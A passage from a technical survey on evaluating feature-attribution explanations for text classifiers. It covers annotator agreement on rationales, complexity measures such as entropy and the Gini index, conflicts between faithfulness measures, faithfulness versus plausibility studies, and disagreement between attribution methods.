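Agreement is lower on hate speech. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's α of 0.49 for HateXplain's rationales and 0.42 for its labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. On a Portuguese dataset annotated by two experts, α was 0.62 for rationales and 0.75 for labels. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate-speech benchmark, raised agreement by giving annotators more guidance and having them annotate the posts again. This makes the scores more consistent, but the annotators may just have learned a shared convention about what to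 mark.

Some of the variation correlates with annotators' age and ethnicity. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) analysed annotations by 744 Black, Latino and white people, who were divided into six groups by ethnicity and by whether they were younger or older than about 36. The texts came from two sentiment datasets and CoS-E. Annotators chose each text's label themselves before marking the evidence for it, and each text received one annotation per group.

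Jakobsen and colleagues kept only the texts that all six groups had given the same label, between 152 and 209 per dataset, to separate disagreement about evidence from disagreement about labels. The groups still differed in which words they marked. On the sentiment texts, younger Black annotators agreed least with the other groups.

The researchers compared these rationales with attributions for 16 transformer models, using attention rollout and layer-wise relevance propagation. Because some groups marked more words than others, they set k separately for each group, based on the average share of words it marked. On sentiment, the attributions generally matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, but for white annotators on film-review sentences they matched the younger group better. With relevance propagation, token F1 averaged 0.29 over the models, and the average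 gap between the best- and worst-matched groups was 0.054. The groups differed little on CoS-E.

When two methods have similar scores, a gap this large could change which one ranks higher, depending on who the annotators are. But with only one annotator per group for each text, the study can't show whether people differ more between groups than within them. Jakobsen and colleagues also found that larger models, which tended to predict labels better, usually had lower agreement with the human rationales, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how plausible its explanations will look.

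The wording of the task also affects which words annotators mark. For CoS-E, annotators were asked to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in their answer. This is a human version of leave-one-out, and it has the same weakness with redundant evidence. If a review contained "great" twice and an annotator thought either one was enough to make it positive, they would mark neither.

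### Giving the human rationale to the model

Carton and colleagues applied faithfulness measures to the human rationales themselves. They measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six datasets, including Movie Reviews and e-SNLI.

Human rationales did not always score well. For RoBERTa, the most accurate model, removing the human rationale lowered the probability of the predicted class by only 0.3 to 0.5 on average, depending on the dataset. On five of the six datasets, keeping only the rationale preserved RoBERTa's prediction less well than that of a much simpler model (logistic regression or a random forest).

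Individual cases show that either the annotator or the model can be responsible:

- An annotator justified the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997 but did not mark the album's title. The remaining words were not enough to support the claim.
- A Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks and the annotator marked one. Removing it hardly changed the prediction, because the other attack was still there.
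- In an e-SNLI pair, the annotator marked "sits" and "laying", which are enough for a person to see the contradiction. They were not enough for the model, which had apparently not learned that the two words conflict.

Carton and colleagues also removed random words from the human rationales. On film reviews and personal attacks, the remaining words usually still supported the prediction, which suggests that the evidence was redundant. A model could therefore rely on only a few of the marked phrases, and a faithful attribution would then miss many of the words annotators had marked.

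In another experiment, Carton and colleagues trained and tested RoBERTa on only the words annotators had marked. It was more accurate than a model using full texts on Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, but not on film-review sentences or personal attacks. The improvement on e-SNLI may come from the annotation rules rather than the quality of the evidence marked. Annotators could mark only the hypothesis in neutral pairs, so a model can recognize these pairs by the missing premise. Carton and colleagues suspect that differences in marking between classes contributed to the result. They conclude that human rationales should not simply be treated as a gold standard.

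### Eye tracking and language models as judges

Zaidan and colleagues suggested in 2007 that eye tracking could collect rationales as annotators read, without highlighting. The film-review sentences that Jakobsen and colleagues used come from an eye-tracking dataset, so researchers can compare where readers looked with what other people marked. The two can differ because readers may linger on a word that is rare or hard to understand, even if it is irrelevant to the sentiment.

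Language models could replace human annotators at lower cost, but what they read can change their judgements. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that reading arguments written by a language model changed how plausible both people and language models considered answers to common-sense questions. The study did not cover token scores, but if the effect carries over to them, seeing an attribution could influence a judge who is asked whether it looks reasonable. Having the judge mark the evidence before seeing the attribution, as human annotators do, would avoid this.

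## Measuring complexity

Complexity measures estimate how much effort a reader needs to understand an explanation. A heatmap that shades three words is quicker to take in than one that shades two hundred words in slightly different tones.

### Why people want concentrated explanations

Chalasani and colleagues, in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, give the example of a loan decision, which customers, data scientists and regulators would all like explained in simple terms. This is hard if hundreds of minor factors have noticeable scores. According to *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024), complexity measures are based on the premise that sparser attributions are more informative to people because they take less mental effort.

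The evidence for this premise is mixed. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, had 110 crowdworkers guess the sentiment of film reviews from rationales, with the other words hidden. The rationales came from a model trained to select between 10% and 50% of a review. When shown 10% of the words, people guessed correctly 61% of the time with the model's rationales and 63% with randomly chosen words. Accuracy began to level off only when people saw about 40% of the words. Very short rationales can leave out context that changes the meaning, such as a "not" before "life-affirming". A heatmap leaves the other words visible, so its readers may need fewer highlighted words than these participants did.

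For image models, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the least complex attribution method was the most useful to people on one dataset, but describes the general link between complexity and usefulness as weak.

### Entropy and the Gini index

Bhatt and colleagues measure complexity by Shannon entropy, a quantity from information theory. One first turns the scores into shares of the total, ignoring their signs:

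pᵢ = |aᵢ| / (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

A token with a score of 0 adds nothing to the entropy. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the weight and ln n when all n tokens have equal weight, so lower values mean simpler explanations. If k tokens share all the weight equally, the entropy is ln k. Raising e to the entropy therefore gives the equivalent number of equally weighted tokens.

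Chalasani and colleagues use the Gini index instead. With the absolute scores sorted from smallest to largest, so that a₍ₖ₎ is the kth smallest, the formula is

Gini = 1 − 2 Σ (a₍ₖ₎ / total) × (n − k + ½) / n

A higher Gini index means a simpler explanation. The index is 0 when all tokens have equal scores. The paper gives the maximum as 1, but the formula gives 1 − 1/n when one of n tokens has all the weight, which is 0.86 for seven tokens.

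The formula comes from *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008), which checked 15 measures against six criteria, four of them borrowed from research on wealth inequality. One criterion is that moving weight from a large score to a small one must lower the measured sparsity. Only the Gini index met all six. The entropy measures tested did not, but their formulas differ from the one Bhatt and colleagues use.

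In the nap sentence, SHAP's absolute scores add up to 0.98. Each "great" has a share of 0.35 / 0.98 = 0.357 and adds 0.357 × 1.03 = 0.37 to the entropy. The total entropy over all seven tokens is 1.47. For the Gini index, the sorted scores are 0, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.12, 0.35 and 0.35. Their weighted sum, with weights falling from 6.5/7 to 0.5/7 in steps of 1/7, is 0.244, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.244 / 0.98 = 0.50.

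The table also shows how many tokens it takes to cover 80% of the total weight. *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026) reports this count alongside the Gini index. The last two rows show the extremes for seven tokens.

| Attribution | Entropy (lower is simpler) | Equivalent number of equal tokens | Gini index (higher is simpler) | Tokens for 80% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 1.47 | 4.3 | 0.50 | 3 |
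| LIME | 1.63 | 5.1 | 0.43 | 4 |
| Gradient | 1.78 | 6.0 | 0.31 | 4 |
| All weight on one token | 0 | 1 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Equal weights | 1.95 | 7 | 0 | 6 |

### Text length

Adding words with zero weight to a text raises the Gini index but leaves entropy unchanged. If five words share all the weight equally, the entropy is 1.61 whether the text has 10 words or 500. The Gini index is 0.50 for the 10-word text and 0.99 for the 500-word text, because it depends on the share of the text that receives weight. Fifty equally weighted words out of 500 have a Gini index of 0.90, so by this measure the explanation is much simpler than one with five words out of 10, even though the reader has ten times as many words to consider.

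This follows from two of Hurley and Rickard's criteria. Duplicating every score must leave sparsity unchanged, and adding scores of 0 must raise it. They acknowledge that the duplication criterion is debatable for some applications, and explanations seem to be one of them. Printing the nap sentence twice with the same SHAP scores doubles the text to read but leaves the Gini index at 0.50, whereas entropy rises from 1.47 to 2.16. Entropy is therefore better for estimating a reader's effort, and the Gini index is better for measuring how selective an explanation is.

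Software implementations may also use a different formula. EvalxNLP's documentation page *Evaluation Metrics* divides the entropy by the number of tokens, which Bhatt and colleagues do not do. The documentation of Xplique, another explanation library, gives a maximum of about ln n, which implies no such division.

Dividing by n can reverse comparisons between short and long texts. SHAP's score for the nap sentence becomes 1.47 / 7 = 0.21. Equal weights on all 512 tokens of a long review give the maximum score for that length, ln(512) / 512 = 0.0122, so the least selective explanation looks far simpler than SHAP's. The values that Dhaini and colleagues report for film reviews, 0.0113 to 0.0121, are close to this maximum. The division doesn't affect the ranking of methods on a single text, but it gives short texts much more influence in an average over texts of different lengths, since the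 maximum for 10 tokens is 0.23, almost 20 times as high as for 512.

Long texts cause another problem because many tiny scores can add up. Suppose two words in a 512-token review hold half the weight and the other 510 tokens share the rest equally. A reader of the heatmap would see two dark words on a pale background. Yet the entropy is 4.16, the same as for an even spread over 64 tokens, and the Gini index is 0.50, the same as SHAP's for the nap sentence. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties of explanations, cautions that entropy is easy to compute but may not match how people think of complexity.

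### Tokens, signs and averages

The way a model splits words can change the complexity scores even if the reader sees the same sentence. Gradient gives "nap" a score of 0.23. If the model had split the word into two pieces scoring 0.115 each, the entropy would rise from 1.78 to 1.98, which is above the maximum for seven tokens, and the Gini index would fall from 0.31 to 0.24. Rare words and names, which models split more often, can therefore make an explanation look more complex. Adding the pieces' scores before measuring complexity restores the original values. Giving the word its highest piece score, as Shen and colleagues do when they select rationales, gives an entropy of 1.83.

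Many transformers also add special tokens at the start and end of a text. Including two of them with scores of 0 raises SHAP's Gini index from 0.50 to 0.61 and leaves its entropy unchanged. A special token with a high score affects both measures. For example, adding one that scores 0.35 raises SHAP's entropy to 1.66 and lowers its Gini index to 0.46. A comparison between methods is fair only if it includes these tokens for every method or for none.

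Chalasani and colleagues had a similar problem with images of handwritten digits, which are mostly black pixels. Even an ordinary model's attributions can have a high Gini index on such data, so they looked at how much the index changed between models rather than at its level.

Both measures use absolute values, so they do not distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 are exactly as complex as scores of 0.5 and −0.5, though in the second pair the two words pull in opposite directions. Both measures would therefore be the same if LIME's score for the second "great" were 0.24, in support of Positive, instead of −0.24.

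A complexity score and a faithfulness score can describe different explanations. ferret's removal tests, including comprehensiveness, used only LIME's three positive scores, which have an entropy of 0.87. The heatmap shows the whole row of scores, which has an entropy of 1.63.

Averaging the attributions of methods that disagree can make the result more complex. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, one method gives two features scores of −1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. Each attribution has an entropy of 0, but their average, −0.5 and 0.5, has the highest entropy possible for two features. Bhatt and colleagues therefore designed a search that moves each attribution towards the average only as long as the entropy keeps falling.

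### Why simplicity is not accuracy

A method that gives all the weight to one randomly chosen word gets the best possible score on both measures. Among real methods, LIME's explanation of the nap sentence is simpler than Gradient's by both measures, but it did far worse in the removal tests.

*GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining why an image classifier chose one class over another, treats a sparser explanation as more likely to be correct, since it should highlight only the features that distinguish the two classes. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline had a Gini index comparable to that of the best methods, but the researchers suspected that its explanations looked sparse partly because they wrongly hid key features. With that baseline, a pixel whose value is zero always scores 0, even if the classifier relies on it.

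One can also make an explanation simpler without changing its ranking. Squaring SHAP's scores for the nap sentence lowers the entropy from 1.47 to 1.02 and raises the Gini index from 0.50 to 0.66. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency stay the same, so they can't show whether the squared scores are less accurate than the originals. *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* reports a real case from tabular data, in which three methods ranked the features of a price model identically and had the same removal score, 0.980, but had Gini indices of 0.616, 0.556 and 0.531. A test would have to use the size of the scores to determine which method got the proportions right.

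For some models, every simple explanation is unfaithful. Suppose a classifier's output is the sum of contributions from 100 words, each 0.01. The correct attribution gives every word 0.01, so its entropy is 4.61 and its Gini index is 0, the worst possible scores on both measures. An explanation that names a single word would be much easier to read, but removing that word would lower the output by only 0.01. Complexity scores therefore depend partly on the model. For example, the correct attributions for the linear models f₁ and f₂ have entropies of 1.28 and 0.80.

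If a model's explanations are too complex to use, developers can change the model. Chalasani and colleagues did this by training on adversarial examples. They proved that, under certain assumptions, this tends to shrink the weights of features that are only weakly related to the label in one-layer networks. On Spambase, a table of email statistics for detecting spam, it raised the average Gini index of integrated gradients by 0.17 and lowered accuracy by 0.9%. On small photographs, the index rose by 0.081 and accuracy fell by 0.57%. They didn't test text transformers. The simpler attributions explain the retrained model, though they may be just as faithful to it as the old ones were to the original.

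The alternative is to simplify the explanation without changing the model, which can make the explanation less accurate. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) describes this loss of accuracy for methods that smooth image explanations. It defines complexity by how rapidly the scores vary across the image. Smoothing can also spread weight over more pixels, so the same explanation could become simpler by that definition but more complex by entropy.

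Complexity scores are still useful for describing how much effort an explanation takes to read. If two explanations are about equally faithful to the same model, the simpler one is usually preferable. If they differ in faithfulness, the scores show how much extra reading the more faithful one requires, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the user. For example, a developer looking for a bug may accept an explanation that includes fifty words, while a loan applicant would want one with five.

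*What Makes a Good Explanation?* similarly recommends maximising robustness, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, subject to a faithfulness constraint. The review also covers effective complexity, which builds such a constraint into the measure by counting the fewest features that keep performance within a chosen tolerance. For the classifier with 100 equal words, keeping the output within 0.10 of its original value of 1 takes 90 words, and rescaling the scores cannot reduce that number. An explanation that picks a random word also no longer gets a perfect score. But finding this number for a real classifier requires running it on partial texts, so the measure has the same problem with unfamiliar inputs as comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

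## Where the measures disagree

Measures of the same criterion can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, even when every measurement is exact. For example, suppose a classifier reads three tokens and its score is 0.8 if token 1 or token 2 is present, plus 0.2 if token 3 is present. The full text then scores 1.

| Rationale | Score of the rationale alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score of the remaining text | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
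|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Tokens 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Tokens 1 and 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Token 1 is the better rationale by sufficiency, because it produces most of the score on its own. Token 3 is better by comprehensiveness, because no other token compensates for its removal, whereas token 2 compensates for the removal of token 1. The measures also disagree about longer rationales. Among the pairs, tokens 1 and 3 have the best sufficiency, while tokens 1 and 2 have the best comprehensiveness.

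Even a single measure can rank two explanations differently depending on which tokens one removes. Explanation infidelity is the average squared difference between the sum of the removed tokens' scores and the resulting fall in the output. For the invented classifier, leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 0.2, and Shapley values are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. When one removes single tokens, leave-one-out has an infidelity of 0 and Shapley values have 0.11, so leave-one-out looks more faithful. The ranking reverses when one removes pairs. Shapley values still have 0.11, but leave-one-out has 0.21 because its scores for tokens 1 and 2 sum to 0, while removing both lowers the output by 0.8.

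Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can all conflict on the same model. In their example with four features, a different attribution scores best on each measure. The attribution that exactly predicts the effect of removing each single feature scores worst on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The model is ordinary in that removing a feature never raises its output.

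### Three choices behind each measure

To locate these conflicts, Shanklin and colleagues write the measures in a common form, the faithfulness functional:

faithfulness of explanation e = A[ℓ(x, x′, e)], with x′ drawn from ν

Here ν determines the altered texts x′ to run the model on. The assessment ℓ turns the model's outputs for x and x′ into a score for the explanation, and A aggregates the scores, usually by averaging. For comprehensiveness, the only x′ is the text without the rationale, and the score is the fall in output. AOPC computes the same score for several rationale lengths. For sufficiency, x′ is the rationale alone, and the score is better the higher the output stays.

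Shanklin and colleagues fit eight measures into this form and sort them into three families.

| Family | What a good explanation must achieve | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The scores predict or track changes in the output | Explanation infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the chosen features changes the output | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, prediction gap on important features |
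| Retained support and invariance | The chosen features keep the output high, or disturbing the others leaves it unchanged | Sufficiency, insertion curve, prediction gap on unimportant features |

Faithfulness correlation correlates the summed scores of random sets of features with the fall in output when those features are replaced. The insertion curve restores features in order of score and tracks how fast the output recovers. The two prediction gaps disturb features with random noise and count a change in either direction, so they can disagree with other measures in the dependence family. If disturbing the top features raises the output, the prediction gap counts this in the explanation's favour, whereas a rise after removing them lowers comprehensiveness.

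What should one conclude from having so many measures? Shanklin and colleagues consider three readings:

- The measures embody rival concepts of faithfulness.
- They share one concept but complete it in different ways, because the concept leaves open what an explanation claims and which comparisons test the claim.
- They measure one fixed quantity, each with its own errors.

They argue for the second reading and call faithfulness "incompletely specified". On this view, no single measure is correct in general. One has to justify the choice of measure by the explanation's purpose, as they try to do for the notices US lenders send to rejected applicants.

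The invented classifier supports them against the third reading, because its sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores conflict even though they involve no sampling and no unfamiliar inputs. Better measurement could not reconcile these scores. Measurement error probably explains some of the disagreement on real classifiers, however. For example, the differences between ways of removing tokens almost vanished when Hase and colleagues trained models on masked texts. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement for a removed feature is part of the definition or part of the measurement.

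Their case against the first reading is weaker. They point out that all eight measures score an explanation using the model's outputs on x and x′, and they take this as evidence of a shared concept. But their functional only covers measures of this kind. It excludes tests of whether the model's internal computation runs through the chosen tokens, which they give as an example of a rival concept. The second reading is therefore convincing for the eight measures, but researchers may still mean different concepts by "faithfulness".

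Sun leans towards a mixed view, in which the tests rest on different assumptions and might measure different aspects of faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey cite a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular measures correlated only weakly, and the method that ranked highest on one often ranked lowest on another. All three readings predict weak correlations, so this finding doesn't show which is right.

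Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs try to settle the matter by definition, using two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement is a correspondence measure with a pass threshold, and the evaluator still has to choose the interventions and the tolerance, although the definition makes these choices explicit. Nguyen reaches a similar position for text generation, arguing that a method should be evaluated together with the question it is meant to answer.

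Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different measures and reporting where they conflict. This is sound as long as the results are not then averaged. Averaging sufficiency and comprehensiveness for token 1 would hide the most useful fact about it, which is that the token is enough for most of the score but not necessary for it.

### Faithfulness against plausibility

The criteria conflict on the nap sentence. If an annotator marks "great nap", Gradient matches the marks better than Partition SHAP, but SHAP does better on both removal measures. Attanasio and colleagues found the same split on ten hateful posts from HateXplain, where SHAP was the most faithful method overall and Gradient the most plausible. Ten posts are too few to establish a pattern, and the results of three larger studies are more complicated.

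Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, tested six attribution methods on BERT and RoBERTa models that classified the sentiment of film-review sentences, the intent behind short commands, and the topics of newsgroup posts. They used GPT-4 in place of human annotators, giving it each text and its label and asking it to rank the words by their contribution. On samples of 74 to 86 texts from the first two tasks, GPT-4's rankings had a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.86 with those of one researcher in language processing.

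Unusually, Lu and Ma also put GPT-4's choice of words through the removal tests. These are the results for BERT on the newsgroup posts:

| Source of the ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.89 | −0.06 |
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Attention weights | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient × input | 0.27 | 0.56 |
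| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Attention rollout | 0.13 | 0.68 |

GPT-4 had no access to the classifier, but the words it chose affected the prediction more than those chosen by four methods that had access. The classifier evidently relied largely on words that a sensible reader would pick. The poor results from gradients and attention on this task therefore can't be explained by the classifier using text very differently from how people do.

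Lu and Ma conclude that explanations can be both faithful and plausible, because Shapley values and LIME did well on the removal tests and shared over 60% of their top four words with GPT-4 on the two tasks with short texts. Chance could account for much of that overlap, since the short texts average between 7.4 and 8.9 tokens, and two random choices of four tokens from a text of 7.4 would share 54% on average. Over full rankings, the attribution methods correlated only weakly with GPT-4. The removal test on the words GPT-4 chose is the study's stronger evidence.

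Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, reached the opposite conclusion, that the most faithful and the most plausible methods differ. They worked on language inference, the task behind e-SNLI. To avoid shortened texts, they measured faithfulness by translation:

1. Fine-tune a multilingual model (multilingual BERT or XLM-R) on English sentence pairs.
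2. Compute attributions for an English pair and for its translation into Bulgarian, German, Spanish or French.
3. Match the words of the two versions with alignment software, and add up the scores of all the foreign words that correspond to one English word.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the English scores and the matched scores.

The idea comes from Jacovi and Goldberg, who suggested that a faithful method should give similar explanations for similar inputs that have similar outputs. To measure plausibility, Zaman and Belinkov compared attributions for English BERT models with the human highlights in e-SNLI. The table shows some of their results. "Norm" and "mean" are ways of reducing each token's vector to one number.

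| Method | Correlation across languages | Mean average precision against highlights | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, norm | 0.72 | 0.651 | 0.31 |
| Layer activation, norm | 0.70 | 0.437 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, norm | 0.61 | 0.633 | 0.31 |
| Saliency, norm | 0.57 | 0.653 | 0.32 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.23 | 0.522 | 0.29 |
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.547 | 0.29 |
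| Gradient × input, mean | 0.06 | 0.395 | 0.29 |
| LIME | 0.04 | 0.407 | 0.30 |

Gradient × input with the norm leads on faithfulness. Saliency leads on plausibility by only 0.002, so the same method is effectively at or near the top on both measures. Across all 13 combinations of method and setting that Zaman and Belinkov tested, the rank correlation between faithfulness and plausibility, calculated from their averages, is 0.57. It rises to 0.79 without the two versions of layer activation. Layer activation is an odd choice for explaining a prediction because it scores each token by the size of a layer's output, and those scores are the same whichever class is being explained.

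The translation test also has flaws, since a method that always gave nouns the highest scores would pass it without using the model. It would penalize a faithful method if the model handled a German sentence differently from its English original, because the method should then give the two sentences different scores. The results hint at this second problem, as the average correlation was 0.41 for Spanish but 0.14 for Thai, and across seven languages it rose with the model's accuracy (r = 0.83).

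The removal measures barely distinguished the methods. Their standard deviation across methods was 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency, compared with 0.25 for the translation test. Zaman and Belinkov attribute this to noise from shortened inputs that are unlike the training data. Whatever the cause, a ranking of these methods by comprehensiveness alone would rest on differences of a few hundredths, and could easily show a conflict with plausibility that another set of training runs would reverse.

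### Evidence that a language model cites

The third study, *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026), examines a different kind of explanation. It prompted Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to give a label, copy passages from the input as evidence, and write a short justification. Because the models generate these passages themselves and no attribution method computes them from the prediction, the findings don't carry over directly to attribution scores.

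The inputs were in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Bengali, and came from e-SNLI, the fact-checking dataset FEVER and HateXplain. The model wrote its justification in the language of the input in one condition and in English in the other. Three tasks, four languages and two models gave 24 comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues defined comprehensiveness as the share of predictions that change after masking the cited passages, and sufficiency as the share that stay the same after masking everything else. Higher scores are better on both measures.

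Switching to English lowered comprehensiveness and raised sufficiency in all 24 comparisons, and 19 of the drops in comprehensiveness were statistically significant. Overlap with the human rationales rose in 16 of the 24 comparisons, mostly on e-SNLI and FEVER. For Qwen on Hindi sentence pairs, comprehensiveness fell from 0.72 to 0.46, sufficiency rose from 0.25 to 0.39, and overlap rose from 0.42 to 0.47. Label accuracy changed by at most 0.01.

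Banerjee and colleagues see a trade-off in which English explanations look better to people but are less faithful. Their abstract says both removal measures show the loss of faithfulness, although sufficiency improved throughout. They interpret improved sufficiency combined with a worse result on the other measure as a sign of rationalisation, because the cited passages would justify the label on their own but the model no longer needs them. This is possible, but the same combination appears on the invented classifier when token 1 replaces token 3 as the rationale, even though the classifier does use token 1. It would also appear if the cited passages repeated information found elsewhere in the text.

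Asking for an English explanation may also make the model's label less likely to change under any masking, which would lower comprehensiveness and raise sufficiency even if the model cited the same passages as before. Masking random passages of the same length in both conditions would test this. The length of the cited passages is a less likely cause, because citing more text tends to raise both measures and citing less tends to lower both.

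On hate speech, there was often no trade-off between overlap and comprehensiveness. For Qwen, both fell in 51% of HateXplain texts, while overlap rose and comprehensiveness fell in only 18%. For one Chinese post, Llama's Chinese explanation cited the slur, but its English explanation left it out and cited more general hostility. On e-SNLI, higher overlap with lower comprehensiveness was the most common pattern, at 41%.

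### Finding the cause of a conflict

A conflict between faithfulness and plausibility can come from the model, the annotations or the attribution, and each calls for a different repair.

Before looking for a cause, one should check that the attribution and the annotation concern the same label, which they don't in the nap sentence. After that, two kinds of evidence help. One is to put the annotator's words through the same removal tests as the attribution's words, as Carton and colleagues did with human rationales and Lu and Ma with GPT-4's. The other is to show the attribution's words to new annotators, without telling them where the words came from, and ask whether they support the label. In clear cases, the results should look like this:

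| Cause | Removing the attribution's words | Removing the annotator's words | New annotators' view of the attribution's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses other evidence | Large fall in output | Small fall | Not evidence for the label |
| The annotations are incomplete | Large fall | Small or moderate fall | Good evidence |
| The attribution is wrong | No larger fall than for random words | Often a large fall | Either |

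Lu and Ma's newsgroup results fit the last row for integrated gradients and attention rollout. Removing the words GPT-4 chose lowered the probability by an average of 0.58, compared with 0.22 for the words integrated gradients ranked highest and 0.13 for those attention rollout ranked highest.

One of Banerjee and colleagues' cases shows a problem with the annotation. A claim in Arabic said that Cairo is the capital of Egypt, and the model selected only the words "its capital is Cairo" from the accompanying text as evidence. Masking those words changed the label to "not enough info", so the prediction depended on them. The human rationale also included a statement that Egypt is a country in North Africa, which lowered the overlap to 0.33, although few people would reject the shorter evidence.

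Another case from Banerjee and colleagues, about a woman who takes an umbrella because it is raining, involves a wrong explanation. With a Hindi justification, Qwen cited both the rain and the umbrella, and masking both changed the label. With an English justification, it cited only the rain, and masking that did not change the label. Banerjee and colleagues present the English result as high overlap with low faithfulness, but overlap was also lower in English, at 0.50 compared with 0.67 in Hindi.

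For the nap sentence, Attanasio and colleagues blamed the model's treatment of "great". The removal scores support this but don't prove it. One could test it by putting "great" into other sarcastic sentences and by replacing "nap" with a neutral word such as "evening". If the model also classifies the other sarcastic sentences as positive, and replacing "nap" barely changes the probability of Positive, the fault lies in the model. If replacing "nap" changes that probability substantially, SHAP's score of zero for the word needs explaining.

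The removal tests in the table can also disagree with each other. Suppose an annotator marks token 1 in the invented classifier's input and an attribution names token 3. By comprehensiveness, the annotator's choice looks irrelevant to the model, because removing it changes nothing. By sufficiency, it looks far better than the attribution's choice. Someone who used only one test could therefore wrongly blame the annotator or the attribution for the mismatch. It is safer to run both tests, to remove the two sets of words together, and to check that the attribution method can find planted tokens on a model of the same type. A mismatch can also have several causes at once, in which case the aim is to find out how much each contributes.

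### When attribution methods disagree with each other

Disagreement between attribution methods is another sign of trouble, and detecting it requires neither annotators nor removal tests. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use attributions at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They minded when methods gave different top features, ranked those features differently, gave opposite signs, or reversed the order of two features they cared about, but not when only the numbers differed.

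Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to have the same rank in both. Two more measures add the requirement that the signs match, and the last two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. The measures can give very different results. With k = 3, SHAP and Gradient have a feature agreement of 0.67 on the nap sentence, since they share "movie" and the second "great", but a rank agreement of 0.

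On news sentences, rank agreement over the top 11 words (k = 11) was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure is strict, because a word ranked second by one method and third by the other counts as a mismatch. Two random orders would score about 0.02, because 11 words were about a quarter of an average sentence. Feature agreement reached 0.61 for gradient and gradient × input. The classifier was an LSTM, so these figures may not hold for transformers.

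In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared both types of network on five datasets, using Kendall's τ over all the tokens in a text. The table gives the range of the five dataset averages for some pairs of methods. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT. Grad-SHAP approximates Shapley values using integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP approximates them using DeepLIFT.

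| Pair of methods | DistilBERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.39 to 0.55 | 0.65 to 0.97 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.58 to 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 to 0.22 | 0.25 to 0.87 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.11 to 0.29 | 0.21 to 0.65 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.22 to 0.81 |

On the transformer, only methods that share an implementation agreed even moderately. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP hardly agreed, although they are meant to approximate the same quantity, so at least one of them must often be far from it. A poor choice of baseline input may have contributed. Neely and colleagues used the padding token, which gave much worse results for integrated gradients than a mask token did in Bastings and colleagues' shortcut tests on BERT.

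A correlation over all tokens also shows more disagreement than a reader would see in the heatmaps, because most words in a sentence have scores close to zero and their order is largely arbitrary. In one film-review sentence, almost every method highlighted the word "technically" and the heatmaps looked alike, but the average correlation was 0.01. Comparing only the top k words avoids this problem but requires choosing k.

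Which methods agree varies from study to study. On Krishna and colleagues' news sentences, gradient-based methods tended to agree with one another. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023), Partition SHAP and LIME agreed most, and every pair that included integrated gradients or gradient × input was in the group that agreed least. In the same paper, perturbation methods matched human annotations better than gradient methods did, whereas Zaman and Belinkov usually found the reverse. The choice between the norm and the mean may be one reason. In Zaman and Belinkov's results, gradient × input was more plausible than occlusion and Shapley sampling with the norm, but less plausible than both with the mean. For text summarisation, *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) reports rank correlations between 0.17 and 0.44 on news articles, with LIME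 usually the outlier.

Agreement among methods is not a reliable sign of quality, although several researchers have judged attention weights by their correlation with other attributions. Methods can agree because they share code or an assumption, as integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP do. They can also fail in the same way. In the earlier function with two occurrences of "great", four methods give both words a score of 0, so accepting the majority result would mean wrongly concluding that neither word contributed to the prediction.

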